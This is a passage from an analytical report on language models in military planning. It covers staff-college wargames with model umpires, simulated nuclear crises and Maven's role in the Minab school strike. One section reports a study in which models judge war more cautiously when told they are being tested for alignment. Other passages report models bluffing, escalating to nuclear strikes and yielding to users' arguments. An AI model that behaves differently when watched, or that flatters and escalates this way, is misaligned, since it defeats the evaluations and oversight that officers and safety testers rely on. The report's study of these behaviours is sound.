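The model's briefing had no risk assessments because its instructions did not ask for any. Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, an instructor and a student who wrote the account, treat this as a lesson in writing better instructions. Better instructions would fix this omission, but the person writing them would have to think of everything the staff needs. With fourteen people in the room, someone may well ask about the missing risk assessments.

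Weist and Kepley also discuss the objection that a coherent draft may hide disagreements about priorities that a staff would have exposed by arguing. They answer that people should validate the draft and debate it. This would work if the other twelve officers spent some of the hours they saved challenging the briefing. If a headquarters gave them other work or cut their posts, it would lose most of the people who might have disagreed.

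### Do the combat-power figures prove the model right?

In another exercise, Weist, Kepley and a second student, Braxton Musgrove, used a model as umpire in a planning wargame. The staff entered its moves, and the model estimated the enemy's response and the losses on each side, according to *Accelerating Decision-Making* in Small Wars Journal. The model could consult doctrine manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both forces.

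For the first course of action, the staff described every friendly action in detail. The results consistently favoured the friendly side, and people often had to correct them. For the second, the staff ran two copies of the assistant side by side, giving one the same kind of detailed prompt and the other only the main effort and the key tasks. The simpler prompt gave more realistic results. Weist and colleagues suggest that too much detail stopped the model from weighing everything else it had been given. The model may also have treated a long list of friendly actions as an argument for the friendly plan and accepted it.

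In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to fix, or hold in place, an enemy force of more than five companies. The model's result left the friendly force with 75 per cent of its combat power after the fight and the enemy with 40 per cent. The officers thought this far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the model's reply relied on the artillery, attack aviation and close air support (aircraft striking enemy troops near friendly ones) available to the battalion. The officers realised they had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect.

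They then reran the turn with weaker support. The table shows the friendly combat power left in each version.

| | Effective air support | Marginal air support |
|---|---|---|
| Effective artillery | 75% | 70% |
| Marginal artillery | 65% | 55% |

Weakening the air support alone takes away 5 points, and weakening the artillery alone takes away 10. Weakening both takes away 20, 5 more than the separate losses combined. The figures all move in the right direction, and the extra loss is plausible because when one kind of support fails, the other can partly make up for it.

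The reruns show that the model's answer depended on fire support in a consistent way, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Weist and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the test "proved that the AI's initial logic was sound". If the correct figures were 60 and 55 in the top row and 50 and 40 in the bottom row, a model that overrated the friendly force by 15 points every time would produce the table above. Such a bias is a real concern because the same exercise had already found the model favouring the friendly side.

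The account also gives only one figure for each version. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some of the 5-point differences could be chance. The staff could have run each version ten times to see how much the figures varied. To find out whether 75 per cent was about right, they needed an outside standard, such as an established combat simulation or estimates from experienced officers who had not seen the model's answer. The doctrinal tables the model used would not be enough, because an enemy with good air defences can make air support much less effective than the tables imply.

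By arguing with the model, the officers found an unstated assumption in their own plan. That discovery is valuable even if the 75 per cent figure was wrong, because they could now ask the air staff how many aircraft the battalion would really get. They would have missed the assumption if they had simply accepted or rejected the model's number.

However, the dispute weakens the finding about prompts. The officers judged the simpler prompt more realistic by comparing its results with their own expectations, and the third turn showed that those expectations contained a hidden assumption. Without an outside standard, it is hard to say which prompt was more realistic.

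### Nine turns in three hours

On 12 November 2025 the college ran a larger wargame in which two groups of sixteen students planned a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by instructors and students who took part, reports that they completed nine turns in under three hours with a model as umpire, while groups working by hand completed one or two in the same time. The article reports a fivefold gain, but it gives nine as the total for both groups. If the groups played separate turns, each completed four or five, and the gain per group was less than fivefold.

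This exercise comes closest to directly measuring how much a faster tool challenges a staff's planning. In the same time, the groups with the model identified 40 per cent more risks and branches than the groups without it. On the sixth turn, for example, the model found that a staging base would run short of fuel, which the students responsible for supply had not noticed. Tracking consumption over many moves is tedious work that is well suited to a computer.

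If the model groups played about five times as many turns, though, they found less than a third as many risks per turn. Some decline is natural, since the early turns reveal the obvious problems, but the students may also have examined each turn less closely. For a staff with a fixed amount of time, the 40 per cent gain matters more than the rate per turn, provided the extra risks were real and important. The participants do not give the number of risks or say who judged them.

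After each turn the model returned 800 to 1,200 words, with tables of losses and fuel. The officers then held a "validation huddle" of 60 to 90 seconds, so nine huddles would have taken less than fourteen minutes in total. Most people need at least three minutes to read 800 words, so officers could check the output in a single huddle only if they had already read it or divided it among themselves. Each turn took 15 to 25 minutes, which left time for either.

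The students overruled the model. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated enemy missile salvoes, corrected optimistic loss figures, and stopped supply units from moving without orders. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that the students had received two hours of training in using AI, including how to override its output. Captain Regina Ebell, one of the students who built the assistant, called it a partner to guide rather than "a magic box that you turn loose and trust blindly".

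Earlier versions of this wargame had also favoured the friendly side. The team credits the improvement partly to more structure, including a standard table for entering moves, tested prompts and a grid that helped the model keep track of locations. In the other wargame, however, a structured prompt made the bias worse. The results may differ because the November team gave the model probability tables for missile attacks that apply to both sides' weapons, while the other staff's detailed prompt listed only friendly actions. Nobody has tested this explanation, so a staff that copies either method should do its own check for bias.

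### Letting the machine disagree

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes an exercise in which another group of students at the college used Anthropic's Claude to judge which of five courses of action an enemy had chosen. The students received 40 pieces of intelligence, one after another, and had no intelligence officer. They told Claude to cite its sources, ask when information was missing or contradictory, and explain any creative suggestion.

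Claude updated its assessment after each report. When students disagreed, they had it justify its conclusions or tried to show why it was wrong. In one case, the enemy had moved bridging equipment up along one of its routes, and the students gave this more weight as a sign of a major attack there than Claude did. Claude's final estimate was a 30 to 35 per cent chance of that attack and a 60 to 65 per cent chance of an attack elsewhere.

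The group let Claude continue with its own assessment rather than telling it to give the bridges more weight, and used that assessment as what Noll and McConnell call a "continuous contrary perspective". This seems a good choice because Kim and Khashabi found that models yield too easily to a user's detailed arguments. If the students had persuaded Claude, they would have lost the second opinion and might have taken its agreement as extra evidence.

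Noll and McConnell do not report which attack the enemy made, so we can't tell whether Claude or the students interpreted the bridges better. Claude and the students worked from the same 40 reports, so the arrangement could reveal differences in judgement but not a false report. The group had time for this sort of argument because assessing the enemy was the whole exercise, whereas the river brigade would have to fit it in alongside its other work.

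### Advice from outside one's own field

A small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model in four planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate, reports from surveys and the vendor's usage data that students used the model mostly in mission analysis. Use fell in the later steps and was much lower when students tested their plans. Those who kept using it said they got better answers in the later steps, but they may have been the most skilled or enthusiastic from the start.

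Chapa and Cantu suggest several reasons. Mission analysis calls for many ideas, which a model supplies easily. Many students had little experience with the tool and gave up in frustration. Members of a small group also found it natural to ask each other. Asking each other is partly good for challenge, since officers who argue with one another also build the common picture that Boyd thought made a force quick. But the model did little to help find faults in the plans, and Chapa and Cantu do not report how much time it saved or what the students did with that time.

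Students were also keener to use the model outside their own specialty, as when an artillery officer had to plan supply or information operations. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they often found its answers redundant. So students relied on the model most in the areas where they were least able to spot its mistakes.

In a two-week exercise at the Army's staff college, 61 students played a division staff, and one medical officer played the corps headquarters above it. The officer had little experience of targeting or intelligence collection but, as Weist recounts in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), could use a language model to supply the division with intelligence updates, damage reports and guidance on these subjects. Summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages now averaged 20. At two minutes a page, each summary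 took 40 minutes to read instead of six.

Using a language model in training does little harm and gives staffs more practice. If the model invents a rocket battery near the river, the instructors can make it part of the game, but a real corps cannot do that. The staff also fed the model's summaries back into it for later forecasts, which in a real operation would carry an early mistake forward from day to day. Weist warns that officers short of time may accept such output uncritically, and that the results may be long but shallow.

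### Rules the teams propose

The teams mostly agree that people must stay in charge, but their practical advice differs. Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to think about a problem before consulting a model, and to treat its output as a list of their possible blind spots. They say officers who start to lose track of the plan should stop and work without the model. They also want training to include exercises that make models fail in front of the people who will use them.

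The Fort Polk brigade did not follow the first of these rules in mission analysis, where an assistant wrote the first draft. Zhi and colleagues' laboratory results suggest that starting from an assistant's draft suits a hurried staff, but not one with enough time. A staff with 23 hours could reasonably ask its section chiefs to read the division's order and note the main tasks before opening the draft. This form of cognitive forcing would take perhaps half an hour.

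The captains at Fort Polk recommend writing limits on AI into a unit's standing procedures before operations begin. An exhausted staff is badly placed to decide what a machine should be allowed to do. They would forbid AI to write the commander's intent, the decisive operation or any product that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation". That exception leaves a large gap, because a hurried commander could satisfy it by reading a machine's statement of intent and nodding. A flat ban would be clearer, at least for the intent, and would match what Bell's brigade did.

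Modern War Institute's captains also want a named validator for each type of product, one authoritative version of every document and a record of changes. They argue that a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that does not adopt it. Naming a validator solves the problem seen on the Vincennes, where nobody had the job of checking the altitude for the ship's captain. But the validator also needs time and an independent source. An engineer who has ninety seconds and only the model's own summary can confirm little more than that a paragraph about the bridges reads well.

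Chapa and Cantu propose checkpoints at which a planning team must compare its work with a model's. They suggest placing these at the initial mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and the risk assessment, with prompts drafted in advance. This would bring the model into the later steps, where the Marine students had stopped using it. Teams could easily treat the checkpoints as a formality. They would have more reason to take them seriously if they first listed the risks themselves and then had to explain which of the model's additions they were rejecting.

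The team behind the November wargame wants AI-enabled wargames to become the default in every planning exercise at the staff college from the 2026–27 academic year. If the college does this without exceptions, it will lose the groups that plan by hand, which provided almost the only comparison in any of these exercises. Even Scale AI, which has an interest in wider adoption, describes experiments with AI in wargames as "weakly instrumented" and short of comparative evidence. Keeping a few groups on the old method would preserve a comparison and give some officers practice for when the network fails.

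Better evidence need not take much work to collect. The Fort Polk brigade had a transcript of what its plans officer said and a copy of the division's order. An observer could compare both with the brigade's published order and count the wrong names, places and times that the section chiefs missed. Together with a log of the corrections made along the way, that count would give a catch rate for the simplest kind of error. Counting the bad assumptions that got through would take longer, because the observer would need to learn the enemy's actual plan from someone at the training centre who knows it.

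## Simulated crises in which language models decide

In a simulated crisis, language models play governments or commanders, and a program records what they choose. Researchers can rerun the same decision fifty times with one sentence changed, which they can't do in a staff exercise, and see how the models' recommendations change. However, almost none of these simulations includes a person who could reject the model's choice, so they reveal little about what a commander would do with its recommendations.

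### How the games work

A researcher gives a model a role, a description of the crisis and usually a list of possible actions. The model picks an action and explains why. In longer games, fixed rules or another model then determine the outcome, and the next turn starts from there. Most studies score each action for escalation, or how much it intensifies the conflict.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models in simulated crises. In each game, one model played eight invented nations for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated, with no predictable pattern, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks.

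*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) is one of the few such studies to compare models with national security experts. Both groups responded to a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies.

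Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. A staff that consults a model needs to know how it behaves, and these games can help show that because a model playing a president does similar work to a model advising one. Each reads about a crisis and recommends an action. The staff should be more careful when the model plays the enemy, because the moves may reflect the model's tendencies more than the enemy's.

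Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn more about threatening than about backing down. They offer this as a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

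### Payne's nuclear tournament

The most detailed evidence on deadlines comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It announced what it intended to do (its signal) and privately chose what it would actually do (its action). Separating the two let Payne measure bluffing. Claude's signals and actions usually matched at low levels of conflict, but its actions often went further than its signals once nuclear weapons were involved.

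The models chose from thirty actions described in words. Payne scored each action, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80, a limited nuclear strike 450 and a nuclear threat against major cities 850. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side won the game if its lead was large enough.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

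| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 also escalated much further under deadlines. The median of its highest score in each game rose from 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which is between the scores for threatening cities and giving a final warning before launch. Claude's median stayed at about 850.

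In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. A military staff that asks a model to play the enemy could get a similarly wrong prediction if the model relies on the enemy's past restraint and overlooks that the enemy is running out of time.

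The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its twelve games, all six would fall in deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. A change of opponents doesn't explain it either. GPT-5.2 played Gemini, the weakest player, more often under deadlines, but against Claude alone it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline.

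Winning these games is a poor measure of good advice, though, because the side with more territory won, no matter how many people a real war of that kind would have killed.

### What the deadline changed

The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games. The open-ended games were about keeping allies or a shift in power between the two states. The deadline games were about a race for minerals, a feared first strike, a threat to the regime and a military standoff. In the first-strike games, models read in their briefing that success required "decisive nuclear action", which strongly encourages escalation whatever the time limit. Among the deadline games, GPT-5.2's highest scores were 450 and 725 in the two mineral games and 950 and 1,000 in the two first-strike games, so the scenario mattered too.

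Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines from those of scenarios, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough to suggest the deadlines were responsible. The mineral race gives this some support because national survival was not at stake. In one mineral race game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and used a nuclear weapon, reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover". Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario with no enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 kept de-escalating, but gives no figures for them. A proper test would run every scenario with and without a deadline.

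A deadline in the game changed the consequences of the models' choices, not the time they had to think. The models went through the same steps on every turn, whether or not a deadline was near. But after the final turn, a losing side had nothing more to lose and its opponent could no longer retaliate. Real wars rarely have such a definite end. If the enemy takes the river bank in the thirty-sixth hour, the brigade still has to fight in the thirty-seventh with whatever it has left.

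Payne's result is therefore very different from the laboratory finding that people rely more on a machine's advice when they have less time to check an answer. GPT-5.2 had as much time as before, but it also had a reason to take risks.

Models may hardly respond to real time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested models in timed negotiations. When they were told the time limit only at the start, they often failed to reach an agreement in time. They did better when the limit was a number of turns, or when every turn included a reminder to act with urgency. The reminder worked better than a countdown, although it gave no information about the time left. The wording of a prompt can therefore make models act urgently when the clock itself does not. In these negotiations, urgency led to agreement rather than aggression, so its effect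 probably depends on what the model is trying to achieve.

### Accidents and missing concessions

Payne's program also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher, and never with a milder one. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that this rule produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament. GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level in both, 950 in one and 725 in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

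The criticism is fair, but these two accidents do not explain the deadline effect. Replacing them with the actions GPT-5.2 chose would lower its median peak under deadlines from 900 to about 790, still far above 175.

No model chose any of the eight options for withdrawing or making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose about 7 per cent of the time. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make concessions harder for models to choose than escalation.

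The game's rules could also explain much of why the models did not concede. The side with the milder action lost territory, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges. Because the game penalized concessions, the result doesn't show that a model would never advise the river brigade to give up the bank and defend higher ground behind it. But a staff that wants to consider a withdrawal should explicitly ask the model for that option instead of waiting for the model to suggest it.

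### Asking the same question again

A staff also needs to know how much a model's recommendation varies when the prompt stays the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, the models chose how far a state should escalate. The options were to not escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a random order.

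The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers about escalation. They recommended threatening or using them in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once could not know that another attempt might have produced a very different answer.

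Asking a model the same question several times would reveal this variation, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Gemini gave the same answer all five times on 72 per cent of the prompts, more than any other model, and it also recommended nuclear use most often. The benchmark has no answer key and no human experts for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would decide more consistently or more wisely.

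Jensen and colleagues also tested adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. These raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant rise for the other five models. GPT-5.2 was also in Payne's tournament, where it changed much more under deadlines. This suggests that a threat to national survival does not fully explain Payne's result. But the comparison is loose, because Jensen and colleagues used a single multiple-choice question, while Payne's crises built over fifteen turns.

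Changing the country had a larger effect than adding the sentences. Across all models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a planning wargame, the enemy's name alone can therefore change how a model plays that enemy.

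Staff officers usually ask open questions instead of offering five options. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that five older models gave substantially different written recommendations when asked the same question again. They were more consistent when asked to respond to a specific incident. An officer may therefore get more consistent answers by asking "How should we respond if the enemy builds a bridge eight kilometres to the south?" than by asking "How should we defend the river?"

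A model acting as umpire can be inconsistent too. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had two recent models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge 378 actions from nine games twice with the same dice rolls. When the models set the odds of success themselves, 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes changed. When they started from the odds in a rulebook and could adjust them, only 3 to 6 per cent changed. A staff whose wargame depends on a model's ruling could therefore give the model a table of odds to start from and run the decisive turn more than once. The study did not test whether the rulings were accurate.

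### When a model is told it is being tested

Even a consistent result may not predict how a model will behave in actual use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked twenty models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost as low or high. Half the prompts began with one extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

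That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all twenty models. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, whereas with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. The main reason was that success and support at home had less weight in the ratings. The relative weight of civilian casualties rose for many models but fell for others.

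Chupilkin does not treat this as evidence of deception, since the models may have taken the sentence as a hint about what to consider. It is still a problem for any headquarters that wants to test an assistant before using it, because one that seems cautious in an announced safety test may give different advice when an officer asks for a plan outside the test.

Presenting a decision as a game can also change whether a model answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Research on simulated crises may therefore record choices that a model would decline to make if the crisis were presented as real. A staff can't assume that an assistant will respond the same way in an exercise and an operation, and the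 word "exercise" in a prompt could itself affect the answer.

How a scenario describes the goal also affects how much models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. In one game, Mistral Large 3 played the United States and reached the highest escalation score with few detectable lies, justifying its coercive actions in legal and institutional language. An officer who read only the justification might find little to object to, so a reviewer should judge the proposed action before reading the justification.

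### Prompts that reduce escalation

If small changes in wording can increase escalation, other small changes should be able to reduce it. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using a small model called Mistral-7B in a version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They also changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and ran each variation ten times.

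| Change to the model or prompt | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Up to 50 words of advice about escalation | about 5.9 |
| Write about balancing aims and risks before acting | 4.61 |
| Write about ways to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 |

The last change reduced the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times across the ten unmodified games. It added fewer than fifty words to the prompt, so any staff officer could do something similar. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

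Their experiment is too narrow to support such a broad conclusion. They chose a model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to restrain, but larger models may respond differently. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A nation that did nothing while its neighbour invaded could score well for restraint. Because models tend to agree with their users, a request for de-escalation may produce a milder plan even when a firm response is needed. These prompts can change a model's advice, but the staff still has to judge whether the change is right.

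The result does not show that more reasoning makes a model more cautious, because the two writing prompts that required the model to think before acting also set the topic. The prompt about de-escalation had twice the effect of the prompt about aims and risks, so the topic seems to matter as well as the extra writing. Payne's models had to reason at length on every turn and still escalated. On one turn, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of further escalation, but then threatened the opponent's cities.

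The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the models' catastrophic choices. But models also differ in many other ways, so isolating the effect of reasoning would require giving one model the same crisis many times and varying only how long it could reason. None of these experiments did that. A staff therefore can't assume that a faster setting makes an assistant more aggressive or that a slower one makes it safer.

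Models may also choose more harmful targets as a crisis goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models and scored the civilian harm expected from the targets they chose. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have become more tolerant of harm, or they may have been responding to a conflict that had become more violent. A staff that has used one conversation for days could check for such drift by describing the current situation in a new conversation and comparing the advice.

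### What a hurried prompt might do

None of these experiments used a brigade staff's prompts, and the main evidence on deadlines comes from Payne's simulated nuclear crises. Applying that evidence to ordinary planning is an inference, but if it holds, a model's advice can shift with how a prompt describes the time available, and a hurried prompt may change the recommendation by itself.

An officer on the river brigade's staff might write, "This is our only chance to stop them and I need an answer now." The first half implies that nothing after this battle matters, much like the final turn in Payne's games. That could lead the model to favour a gamble, such as committing the armoured battalion at once instead of holding it back. The second half shows only that the officer is in a hurry. The negotiation experiment suggests that this could also affect the answer, even though it adds no information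 about the river or the enemy.

The prompt should include real deadlines, because they should affect the plan, but it need not mention that the officer is in a hurry. If the enemy will arrive in thirty-six hours, a defence that takes forty-eight to prepare is useless. The officer should state when the enemy is expected, how long the battalions need and what the brigade can do if it loses the bank, such as falling back to a second line.

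The staff can then check whether the wording matters by asking for a recommendation three times with the plain version and three times with the urgent one, each in a new conversation. If the recommendation is to keep the armoured battalion back with the plain version and to send it forward with the urgent one, the staff should find out why before showing the commander either plan. If only one of the six answers differs, that may be chance. The check might take ten minutes, which even a staff with only three or four hours to test its plans can probably spare.

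A shifted recommendation would do more harm if nobody questioned it. Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried people were more likely to accept bad advice. A hurried staff might therefore get worse advice when it is least likely to notice, but this combination is untested. Jensen and colleagues propose future studies of how people and models decide together. One such study could give officers the same crisis, advice from a model that received either a plain or an urgent prompt, and either ten minutes or an hour to decide. Comparing the four groups would show how much of any change in their decisions came from the model's advice and how much from their own lack of time.

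## What is known from current operations

In a real war, unlike in most simulated crises, people decide whether to act on what the software recommends. The best-documented recent case is Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Most of the public evidence is about targeting (choosing what to strike), and very little is about the kind of planning the MDMP covers. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

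### What Maven does, and where its language model fits

According to Kahn and colleagues, Palantir's Maven Smart System includes computer vision, which picks out objects in images, and data integration, which brings together reports from many sensors and databases. Neither needs a language model. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva also combine battlefield data and let officers search it.

US combatant commands were already using Maven heavily before the war to share and analyse planning data, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The Marine Corps has since opened it to all its commands, as Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reported in October. The Pentagon's AI chief told Defense One that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Staffs no longer have to copy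 figures between those systems, but they may also lose a way to catch errors by comparing them. In June 1980, for example, officers recognised a false missile warning partly because different command posts saw different numbers.

In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official explained how target lists are made. Specialist analysts designate a building as a possible target, often years ahead and with several layers of oversight, and enter it in a database on Maven. The entry might not be looked at again until a commander considers a strike. Planners then draw a list from the database, sometimes with a language model such as Anthropic's Claude, and can reorder it by distance or the chance of destroying each target.

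On this account, the model sorts entries that people made earlier, so it can put an out-of-date entry near the top. Other reports describe a larger role. According to Air Force Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Of these uses, simulating battles is closest to a planning wargame, but it is unclear from the phrase how many plans the staff tested or whether any of them changed. Maven has since replaced Claude with other models, which may behave differently.

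### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency predates the war. With Maven, twenty people in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues take this comparison from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco and add that the time needed to target accurately fell by a factor of 100.

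Many of the two thousand people were presumably moving data around, which software does better. But some may also have noticed mistakes as they worked, just as the fourteen officers at Fort Leavenworth might have asked about a missing risk assessment. The comparison is good evidence of saved labour, but Kahn and colleagues give no error rate for either group, so it shows little about how well each caught mistakes.

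In the Iran war, Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, when it had once taken hours or days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once and analysts had prepared entries long before, so this rate does not measure how long anyone spent on a particular target.

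### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

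The Pentagon has not published a finding on the cause of the Iran school strike, so this account relies on leaks. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation held the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, which US forces were attacking. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error.

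In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but did so in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Others then reviewed the site several times without correcting the database. These details come from press reports that 25 senators summarised in a letter of 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

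Leaks about the last stage before the strike point to two different failures. According to CNN's sources, as recounted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the Pentagon's review, said in September that Maven had recommended the school as a target because military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

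If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a useful warning and commanders overrode it, much as planners set aside the findings of Gerber's red team. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff were relying on a check that the software did not perform. Both accounts could be true, because a program can easily warn that an entry is five years old, but it would have to compare the entry with recent images to detect a playground on a supposed naval base.

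Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). This would help a staff that had no such check, but it wouldn't stop commanders from ignoring warnings.

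Erfan also reports, citing Bloomberg's investigation, that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. The staff cuts reduced the built-in challenge to targeting decisions, and they could have happened without any AI. With a thousand targets, ten reviewers would have had a hundred each, while one reviewer could have looked at only a small share.

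It is also unclear how much time the haste saved. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If checking recent images of a target takes twenty minutes, checking a thousand targets would take about 333 hours, or a little over eight hours for forty analysts. Moving targets would need another check just before the strike, but analysts could check a fixed site such as a school earlier. Commanders may have wanted to hit fixed sites while they still had surprise, but they could have left doubtful ones off the first day's list.

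### The Pentagon's replies

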